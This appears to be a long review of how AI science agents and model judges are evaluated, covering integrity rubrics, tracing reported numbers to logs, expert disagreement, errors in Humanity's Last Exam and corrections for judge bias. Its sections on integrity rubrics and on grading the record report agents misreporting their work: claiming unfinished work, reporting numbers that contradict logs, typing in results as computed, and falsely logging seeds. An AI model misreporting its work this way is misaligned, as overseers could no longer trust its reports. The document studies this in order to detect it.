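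Each agent receives the scientist's original paper, its code and data, and a description of the follow-up. The agent can also read all of the scientist's conditions for success before it starts. It must submit a new paper with its code and logs. One rubric covers what the follow-up must achieve, and a separate integrity rubric covers faults that would make the work untrustworthy regardless of its results. In a plasma problem, for example, the reference values in the paper must come from a separate logged calculation that the agent did not adjust to fit its own results.

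GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times with access to the files, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed that it was. Nine agents wrote the 135 submissions, of which 114 failed the integrity rubric. Many had several faults:

| Fault | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code differ | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
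| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

A grader who read only the papers could hardly have found most of these faults. But the figure of 114 also depends on a strict rule, because a single failed criterion fails the whole submission. The integrity rubrics average about 18 criteria. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria at random, a flawless paper would fail about 30% of the time:

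1 − 0.98¹⁸ = 0.30

Strictness doesn't explain most of the failures, though. If submissions have to meet only 90% of the integrity criteria, 31 pass instead of 21, and 104 still fail.

The choice of judge matters more. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics and passed twice as many as the first judge, GPT-6 Astra. Both judges ranked the OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight agents in the same order. This agreement is reassuring because GPT-6 Astra was also one of the agents being graded and did best, passing the integrity rubric on 11 of its 15 papers. The judges ran in different software, so the difference in leniency may not come entirely from the models.

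### Tracing a number to its source

A judge that reads the files has to decide whether each number in the paper really comes from the experiment that the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model:

1. Extract each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, with the words around it. For a table, use the row label, column header and caption.
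2. Collect every number in the result files, with its label. Leave out anything the agent wrote for people to read, since a number in the agent's prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported number.
4. Score how well each entry's label matches the words in the paper.
5. Repeat the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. Certify the reported number only if its best score reaches 0.12 and beats every decoy.

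The score in step 4 is:

score = shared words / √(different words in the two combined × words in the paper's passage)

Suppose the passage has nine relevant words, the label has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify it. Human annotators also concluded that the number had come from the wrong source.

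This kind of error was typical. The researchers hand-labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest were not necessarily invented, since an agent may compute a value without saving it. A simple search for the value would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

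People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and people could trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A grader that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong about most of them. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized more of the genuine numbers than the program did but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A sensible arrangement might be to let the program certify what it can and have people check the rest. Somebody would still have to judge the science, because even a certified number can come from a badly designed experiment.

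### How the rubrics compared with the scientists

Lee and colleagues tested their rubrics against the scientists' own opinions. The author of each original paper read three AI-written follow-ups, without knowing which agent had written them, and answered three questions. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. They then checked whether the rubrics covered each one and, if so, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

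| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer point out? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the scientific standard of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about the goal. On scientific quality, it agreed with 64% of the criticisms that the rubrics covered, or 69% if each paper counts equally. It agreed with only 35 of 73 criticisms (48%) when those that the rubrics missed are included.

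The scientists could evidently say in advance what a successful follow-up had to contain, but they found it much harder to anticipate everything that would make one good. One scientist complained that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Another wrote that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. The rubric for that paper covered its use of the literature, and the judge confidently rated it highly because the paper compared its method with many others. The judge was right about the comparisons but missed the weakness in the argument that the scientist had noticed.

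The researchers suggest turning the scientists' new criticisms into rubric items, which would help with some of this. The rubrics missed most on the papers that drew the most criticism, so there are many criticisms to draw on. But a criterion such as "the paper tells a coherent story" would depend on the judge's own assessment, which a detailed rubric is meant to avoid.

The complete agreement on the 41 points is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it doesn't measure how often the judge criticized work that the scientists would have accepted. No submission met all of the scientists' conditions for success, so the study couldn't test whether the rubrics correctly identify a successful paper. The scientists saw only the papers and weren't asked whether the numbers matched the logs, so their answers don't confirm the integrity verdicts.

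### Problems with grading the record

The most obvious objection is that tool records are very long. Kimi K3's runs on *Into the Unknown* had a median of 4,409 recorded steps, far more than a scientist could reasonably read. A model judge is faster (grading took about 28 minutes per submission) but may overlook things in so much text. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shortens very long tool outputs to keep its judge's verdicts stable. It tries to preserve what the judge needs, but any evidence in the deleted text is lost.

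In *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the record five steps at a time and takes notes on what the agent did and believed. Each note must quote the record, and a program discards any note whose quotation isn't there word for word. Only the result of an action that the agent carried out can support or refute a belief, so an agent gets no credit for merely writing that it checked something. In 119 runs on 12 tasks, such as designing chips and training language models, only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real according to the logged results.

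A grader may also mistake an incomplete record for poor work. One of Shi and colleagues' scores measures whether an agent's experiments answer questions that it has written down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. The researchers warn that a model scores low on this measure if its record omits its reasoning, so Claude Opus 5 may have planned its experiments well. Brueckner and colleagues face a similar difficulty in K-Bench, where the judges open the output files as well as the transcript but grade reasoning only as far as the transcript shows it.

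A model's written reasoning is doubtful evidence because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) therefore grades only what an observer could see the agent do. For scientific work, that would mean the tool calls, inputs, outputs and files, all of which software can log automatically.

Probably the most serious objection is that a grader who sees the record of tool use may penalize an unusual but valid method. In one of the *Into the Unknown* tasks, the agent had to run every method ten times with different random seeds. Claude Opus 4.8 ran one method, which measures at fixed grid points, only once because its result would not depend on the seed. In another task, it skipped some computationally demanding quantum simulations after arguing that they would be identical to ones it had already run. It had confirmed this on two of the four test problems. Both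 decisions might be acceptable in ordinary research, but the researchers who audited the runs counted them as unauthorized reductions of the task.

Graders can check the work without prescribing every step. In *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), experts identify valid alternative methods while they design each task. Evaluators then rerun the agent's code from scratch and grade only the results from that rerun. They score building the model, running it and validating the result separately. On a task about an optical component, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but only 41.9% for validation. When evidence is missing, the agent loses marks only on the criteria that depend on it.

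Evaluators could deduct points only when the record contradicts a claim or fails to support one that needs evidence. A paper that reported running the grid method once, and explained why, would lose no points. Claude Opus 4.8 would still lose points, because it wrote in its log of attempts that every method, including the grid, had ten seeds.

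## How reliable are experts, and what does their time cost?

Most of the agreement figures so far measure how closely a model judge matches an expert's verdict, on the assumption that the expert is correct. But experts may disagree with one another, so that a judge that matches one contradicts another. They may also agree and be wrong, in which case a judge that gets the science right looks inaccurate.

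### How disagreement limits a judge

Suppose that one of two outputs really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

The dietitians who compared health advice for Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues agreed 75% of the time, which makes p about 0.85. A judge that was always right would therefore agree with a given dietitian only 85% of the time, and a judge exactly as good as a dietitian would score 75%. The same calculation for other groups gives:

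| Experts | Agreement with each other | Agreement with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians comparing health advice | 75% | 85% |
| Psychologists comparing health advice | 72% | 83% |
| Conference reviewers comparing papers | 61% | 73% |
| Graduates comparing AI-written reports | 58% | 70% |

The reviewers' figure is the one that Bao and colleagues calculated, from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

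The last row helps explain an odd result from *The Alien Space of Science*, where the model judge agreed with individual graduates more often (68%) than they agreed with one another. If their errors were independent, the judge would have been right about 95% of the time. That figure is very rough, but it shows that a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without anything unusual happening.

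Several experts per output make a better standard than one. A perfect judge would agree with a single dietitian 85% of the time, but with the majority vote of three dietitians 94% of the time. Using three triples the cost, and it helps only if the experts make different mistakes. If they all learned the same outdated rule, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

### Blind comparisons of synthetic routes

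Chemists have compared computer-planned syntheses with published ones since before ChemCrow. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018) reports a double-blind test in which 45 graduate-level chemists in China and Germany chose between pairs of routes to nine molecules, one from the literature and one from the researchers' program. The chemists chose the program's route 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant. In a second test, they chose it 68% of the time over routes from an older kind of search program, so they were evidently not choosing at random.

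In *Computational planning of the synthesis of complex natural products*, Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues (2020) asked synthesis experts to guess whether a person or a program had designed each route, and the experts largely couldn't tell. The researchers also carried out three of the program's syntheses in the laboratory.

People often cite these results as evidence that the programs plan as well as chemists do, which may be right. The results are weaker evidence of how reliable chemists are as graders. A result of 57% could mean that nearly every chemist preferred the same five of the program's nine routes, which would be nearly perfect agreement, or that they split almost evenly on all nine, which would be close to chance. An expert who can't tell who designed a route may also still be able to tell whether it will work.

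### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A second expert may miss an error that both experts share, or one that neither has time to look for. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test language models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI tools. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading.

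One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, so a model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong. But physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and geochemists don't count it as part of the Earth.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's makers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe how they chose the questions. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but were not expected to verify the full solution, so the several people who approved each question had not necessarily solved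 it.

Selecting questions that models fail also selects wrong answers, because a model that answers correctly will seem to fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models fail 15% of the other 950:

- About 143 sound questions survive the filter.
- Nearly all 50 faulty ones survive as well.
- The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 26%.

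These numbers are invented, but the filter would let through 19% of the questions, close to the real ratio of 13,000 submissions from 70,000 logged attempts. Careful contributors who rarely made errors could still have produced an exam with a high error rate.

The exam's makers had audited it themselves before releasing it. In two rounds of 200 questions, students from leading US universities solved the questions in full, and the organizers, authors and auditors discussed every apparent error until they agreed. The makers estimate from this that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set. After FutureHouse's audit, they ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which put the disputed share at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

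Most of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from how the auditors counted. The makers have a reasonable case for the stricter count, because several times only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. They also point out that some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. But a question that experts can settle only by asking its author is a poor test of whether a model is right, and even 18% is a lot for an exam whose answers are meant to be unambiguous.

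### The revised question sets

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam. They sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Faulty, then revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

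Some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 46% isn't the share of official answers that were wrong. Among the 1,832 questions that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were invalid. The reviewers were more often undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities, where they marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers as uncertain.

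It is sometimes hard to tell an error from a disagreement. One computing question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects each token. The task was to say how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because calculations on real hardware round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1 if the models are identical. Their answer is clearly better for a question about the algorithm, but someone who had seen the two calculations diverge on a real machine could still defend the original.

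Other evaluators have begun to replace the original exam. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The same update adopted a revised physics benchmark and corrected ambiguous or erroneous questions in another test. Evaluators increasingly maintain their answer keys, as programmers do with code.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

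Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for questions that models failed, and didn't require reviewers to check the full solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had much better conditions. It collected 50 unpublished problems from leading theoretical physicists, mostly variations on calculations they had already published. One problem was to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, whereas the published paper had used five dimensions. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

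The researchers avoided model judges because an algebraic answer can take many equivalent forms, and a judge translating between them might introduce errors. Instead, they added specific values to each problem so that the answer became a number or a series of numbers, which is easy to compare and hard to guess.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. Its score was lower at first because the experts who set the problems had made subtle mistakes in some of their solutions. The researchers found these mistakes when they reviewed Astra's apparent errors with the experts, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions.

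This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a single expert's solution as ground truth. The experts were specialists working on their own kind of problem, they had no incentive to trick the model, and some had used AI tools to help. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key also account for a larger share of the apparent failures. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, they account for less than a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but most of the failures of one that would otherwise score 98%.

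The published account doesn't describe a similar check of the answers that matched the key, so an error made by both Astra and an expert could have gone unnoticed. They are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong long decimal by chance, but both might have used the same faulty formula from the literature. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions. The key accepts the conventions that appeared in their runs, so a future model that makes another legitimate choice could still lose the point.

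### What an expert's time costs

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that when a solution involves a long chain of reasoning, experts often have to work through it themselves before they can spot a mistake. Grading can therefore take nearly as long as solving the problem.

Model judges are extremely cheap by comparison. The K-Bench team spent $997 on 4,806 assessments of scientific agents' work, or about 21 cents each. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, 21 cents buys between seven and eight seconds of it. At that assumed rate, the same number of expert assessments would cost:

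| Depth of the expert's work | Time per item | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a research idea, as in the Chicago survey | 3 minutes | 240 | $24,000 |
| Brief review of an exam question | 5 minutes | 401 | $40,000 |
| Solving a TheoPhysEval problem | 8 hours | 38,448 | $3.8 million |

The first row is calculated from the 15 minutes that scientists took, on average, to rate five ideas for Bao and colleagues. The last row is an upper estimate, since a typical TheoPhysEval problem takes a leading specialist about a day or less. None of these people were grading an agent's files. That might take an expert an hour or two if it included opening the files and rerunning some of the code.

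So expert grading could cost from 24 to nearly 4,000 times as much as K-Bench's judges, depending on what the expert does. At the low end, the expert gives an opinion about whether something looks right, which is roughly what a model judge already provides. Paying for experts makes most sense when they have time to find what a quick reading would miss.

Prizes are another way to pay experts, but the results depend heavily on what the prizes reward. The exam's $500,000 prize pool averages $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, though only 550 questions could win anything. The money went to people who wrote difficult questions. Using some of it to pay a second person to solve each question independently would probably have caught many of the wrong answers before release.

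### Writing, grading or auditing

An evaluator with a limited budget can have experts write the rubrics and reference answers, grade the outputs, or audit a model judge's verdicts. FrontierScience, with 60 research questions and 16,200 answers, gives an idea of the scale. If a rubric takes four hours to write and review, and an answer takes 20 minutes to grade, the three options come to:

| Use of the experts | Expert hours |
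|---|---|
| Grade all 16,200 answers | 5,400 |
| Write 60 rubrics for a model judge | 240 |
| Audit 200 of the judge's verdicts | 67 |

On these assumptions, writing a rubric takes as long as grading 12 answers. A rubric is clearly worthwhile for FrontierScience, which has 270 answers per question. For K-Bench, which has nine runs per request, experts could grade every run in less time than they would need to write a rubric for each request. Grading every run would still take about 534 hours, and the next new model would need grading too.

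A mistake in a question's rubric would affect all 270 answers to that question, so extra expert time is probably best spent on writing an independent second solution to each question before any model attempts it.

An audit takes little expert time because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of answers. If experts agree with 82% of 200 randomly chosen verdicts, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 verdicts. A sample of 200 is therefore large enough to reject a bad judge, but too small to choose between two good ones.

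Auditors should check a random sample of cases first, then spend any remaining time on cases where several model judges disagree. Checking disputed cases finds more errors per hour, but auditors can't measure the judges' overall accuracy from those cases alone, and they would miss every mistake that all the judges make.

### Expert grading with help from a model

Models can also help experts decide which questions to recheck, because a model's confident disagreement with the answer key is a sign that the key may be wrong. On the exam questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) was 63 points with the original questions and answers, and 28 with the corrected ones. The model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong. An expert with time to recheck only 100 questions could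 sensibly start with the ones where the model confidently disagrees with the key.

This works less well once the expert has seen the model's answer. A physicist who knows that Astra got a different number has a good reason to recheck her calculation, but she may also steer it toward Astra's number. The risk is limited in theoretical physics, because she can point to the faulty step and a colleague can confirm it. It is greater where the verdict is a matter of judgment, or where checking a claim means searching a large literature for support.

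*HLE-Verified* is open to this objection. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the researchers' own experts saw the results before deciding which questions were sound. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, but the experts who made the final decisions could also consult repairs suggested by models. Models then scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the revised questions.

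The researchers take this as evidence that the original questions had hidden what the models could do. They are probably mostly right, since many of the corrections fix arithmetic, signs or missing information that anyone in the field can verify. But scores would also rise if experts had favored the models' answers when unsure. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but there is no sign that they favored their own models. Qwen3-Max gained 34 points, less than GPT-5.2 (38) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (40). This comparison would not reveal a bias toward answers that most models share.

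Evaluators can keep the expert's verdict independent by having the expert grade the output alone and record a verdict, then read the model's criticisms and record a second one. The BEAR-Bench reviewers, by contrast, saw the judge's verdicts first.

An evaluator who records experts' verdicts before and after they read the model's criticisms can count how often the model changed their minds. Some of the outputs should contain planted errors, and some of the criticisms should be deliberately false. If experts accept the true criticisms and reject the false ones, the model is helping them grade. If they accept both, they are deferring to the model, and the evaluator is paying expert rates for the model's opinion.

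## How grading errors change a measured capability

If a judge wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails, the measured pass rate is still correct. Usually the two kinds of mistake don't balance, so the measured capability differs from the true one. The calculations below treat every output as either correct or wrong and take the experts' verdict as the truth, although experts make mistakes too.

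Let s be the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) and f its false-pass rate (the share of wrong ones it passes). If a system truly succeeds on a share p of its tasks, the judge passes s × p of all outputs rightly and f × (1 − p) of them wrongly. The observed pass rate is the sum:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

### Equal errors shrink a gap

All the success and error rates in the worked examples here are illustrative, and none comes from the ChemCrow study. Suppose that a model truly succeeds on 80% of tasks with tools and 40% without, and that a judge has s = 0.85 and f = 0.30 for both kinds of output:

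- With tools: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.74
- Without tools: 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.52

A gain of 40 points looks like a gain of 22. Subtracting one equation from the other shows why:

observed gap = (s − f) × true gap

Here s − f is 0.55, so a true gap of 40 points is measured as 0.55 × 40 = 22 points. Since s − f can't exceed 1, equal error rates never exaggerate a gap, and they can't reverse it as long as s is larger than f. If s equals f, the judge passes correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the measured gap disappears.

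*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a judge also overrates systems whose true success rate is below f / (1 − s + f) and underrates those above it, where s is the share of correct outputs it accepts and f is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. In this example the threshold is 67%, so the judge raises the unaided score from 40% to 52% and lowers the tool-augmented score from 80% to 74%, even though it is not biased toward either style.

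### Unequal errors can reverse it

Now suppose that the judge's errors depend on how an answer reads. For terse, tool-based answers s = 0.70 and f = 0.10, and for fluent, unaided ones s = 0.95 and f = 0.50. Out of 100 outputs of each kind:

| Output | Correct | Wrong | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, with tools | 80 | 20 | 56 | 2 | 58% |
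| Fluent, unaided | 40 | 60 | 38 | 30 | 68% |

The judge reverses the comparison, making the model seem better without tools, because it fails 24 correct terse answers and passes 30 wrong fluent ones. Within each kind of output, it still passes correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones (s is larger than f in both rows).

A smaller difference would have hidden the gain without reversing it. If the judge passed a third of the wrong fluent answers instead of half, both kinds would score 58%. In Bran and colleagues' first preprint, the GPT-4 judge's grades hid ChemCrow's lead, and in the published version they reversed it. Unequal errors could explain both results, but a dozen or so tasks with grades from 1 to 10 are not enough to estimate s and f.

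A judge can agree with experts on most outputs and still reverse the measured effect of tools. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a system's score by up to 10 points in either direction. If a judge has 90% agreement on both tool-augmented and unaided outputs, but its only mistakes are failing correct tool-augmented outputs and passing incorrect unaided ones, it can lower a true score of 80% with tools to 70% and raise a true score of 65% without tools to 75%. The 15-point gain from tools would then be measured as a 5-point loss.

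The same researchers describe an extreme case, similar to that of the BFF-Bench judges that relied on their own answers. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and every contestant correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge's, so the judge marks it wrong and ranks the contestants in exactly the reverse of their true order.

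Evaluators therefore need to validate a judge separately on each kind of output they want to compare. A single figure for a mixture of terse and fluent answers would hide the difference in how accurately the judge grades each kind.

### How much real judges' errors vary

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) provides an example from outside science. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims about them. The scorer achieved an F1 of 0.916 on a sample of 288 responses, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on how the question was phrased.

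On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher with a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral prompt. A reference rater's labels showed a rise of only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The reference rater was also a language model, so the result shows that the scorer's errors differed from another model's, and a human check might give different numbers. Each false-alarm rate was calculated from 20 to 38 responses, and Crayton could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

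Coding agents, which use tools throughout their work, have better reference labels because running a project's tests shows whether a fix works. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three model judges assess fixes that 35 agents had written for 250 real software issues. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even after Li adjusted for the task. Presumably a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct work. This error exaggerates progress. In eight of 60 comparisons between successive versions, the judges' verdicts were enough to establish an improvement when the test results were not.

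Li also found that one of four judges reversed the ranking of two agents on a set of customer-service tasks. One agent's success rate was nine points higher by the benchmark's own measure, which checks only whether the agent left the database in the right state. The judge ranked that agent lower after penalizing a procedural habit. The penalty may have been reasonable, but the benchmark doesn't measure that habit.

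### Correcting the pass rate

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the first equation for the true success rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the reversal example, the formula gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.80 with tools and (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.40 without, which are the true rates. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

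The true success rate can be estimated from the observed pass rate p as (p − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes and f is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. This estimate is unreliable when s is close to f. If s = 0.55 and f = 0.45, dividing by 0.10 turns a chance error of 3 points in the pass rate into an error of 30 points in the estimate. If s and f are equal, no correction is possible because every true success rate produces the same pass rate. The formula can also give impossible values. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.30, an observed pass rate of 25% gives a success rate of −9%, which means that chance error lowered the pass rate or that the assumed error rates are wrong.

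Evaluators also have to estimate s and f from a limited number of expert-graded outputs. In the example with fluent answers, 100 expert grades would include about 60 wrong outputs, so an estimate of f could easily be 6 points off. An estimate of 0.44 would put the success rate at 47%, and one of 0.56 would put it at 31%, though the true rate is 40%.

Using error rates from the wrong kind of output is worse. Suppose the evaluator pools the 200 outputs in the table above. The judge passes 94 of 120 correct outputs and 32 of 80 wrong ones, so the pooled rates are s = 0.78 and f = 0.40. Correcting both scores with these rates gives 47% with tools and 73% without, which widens a false 10-point deficit to 26 points.

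Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them:

| Method | Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
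| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (s − f = 0.09) than Qwen's (s − f = 0.38). Using separate error rates for the two models removed the confident wrong conclusion but left an interval too wide to be useful. Similarly, when Li corrected an agent's scores using error rates from its previous version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. An evaluator therefore can't safely validate a judge once and keep using the result as models change.

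The formula works even when the expert-graded sample and the test contain different shares of correct outputs, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this for samples with between 30% and 70% correct answers. The paper also presents an alternative method that needs fewer expert labels, but that method's estimates were off by as much as 14 points when the shares didn't match.

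Evaluators can add extra wrong outputs to the sample, which helps because a good system produces few of them. Crayton estimates that detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 negative cases in each group, which here would mean wrong outputs. If 80% of tool-augmented outputs are correct, experts would have to grade about 1,460 to find that many wrong ones. Planting errors would require much less grading, but planted errors measure the false-positive rate properly only if they are about as hard to spot as natural ones.

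### Combining judge and expert verdicts

Evaluators can also correct the judge's average without estimating s and f. A model judge grades a large sample, and both the judge and an expert grade a separate, smaller one. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the small sample

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. For the fluent answers, the judge's average is 0.68 and the expert's verdicts are 0.28 lower on average, so the estimate is 0.40. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The small sample has to be a random draw from the same system's outputs.

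The estimate is right on average, but chance still affects it. Its standard error, the typical size of that chance error, depends on the variance of the judge's verdicts and the variance of the expert–judge differences:

standard error = √(variance of verdicts / number judged + variance of differences / number expert-graded)

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 expert-graded ones, the fluent-answer judge gives:

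√(0.218 / 1,000 + 0.242 / 100) = 0.051

The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049, so adding the thousand judge verdicts has made the estimate slightly less precise. This judge is wrong so often that the difference between its verdict and the expert's varies about as much as the expert's verdict does (variances of 0.242 and 0.240).

A judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 would reduce the standard error to about 0.027. Experts would have to grade about 324 outputs to get the same precision without a judge.

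An evaluator can guard against a bad judge by taking a weighted average of the combined estimate and the experts' average, with more weight on the combined estimate if the judge is good. For the fluent-answer judge, the best weight on the combined estimate is 45%, which lowers the standard error to 0.044. This improves on experts alone, but only by as much as about 25 more expert grades would.

If the evaluator instead used the same 100 expert grades to estimate s and f, the standard error would be about 0.097 with the fluent-answer judge and 0.030 with the more accurate one. The correction formula is therefore a poor choice when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern from theory and simulations, where methods like prediction-powered inference have the largest advantage when s − f is small.

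Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated when using the correction formula is better than having experts grade outputs. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge that is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the true success rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

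### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is weaker than the model it grades, adding any number of its verdicts improves precision no more than doubling the number of expert grades would, whatever formula is used. If 200 expert grades alone would give the required precision, at least 100 are still needed with such a judge.

Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and that the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and all its mistakes are correct answers that it fails. It then fails 200 answers, and only half of them are really wrong. An expert has to look at the failed answers to find out which half, so the verdicts save some work but can't replace the expert. In general:

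greatest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's verdicts. In the best case just described, r² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones, r² falls to 0.20 and the factor to 1.25. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, r² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two.

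The proof depends on several conditions:

- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. Dorner and colleagues have in mind tasks where judging is about as hard as answering.
- The experts grade a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate is right on average and uses no information about individual tasks beyond the verdicts.
- Both the judge and the experts give pass-or-fail verdicts. (If the judge gives probabilities, a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference.)

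The illustrative judge of terse answers meets the condition on accuracy, because it agrees with experts 74% of the time and the model with tools succeeds 80% of the time. Its verdicts could make 100 expert grades as useful as 131 at most. The limit does not apply to the judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, which is right 95% of the time about a system that succeeds 40% of the time. That judge could make 100 expert grades as useful as about 500.

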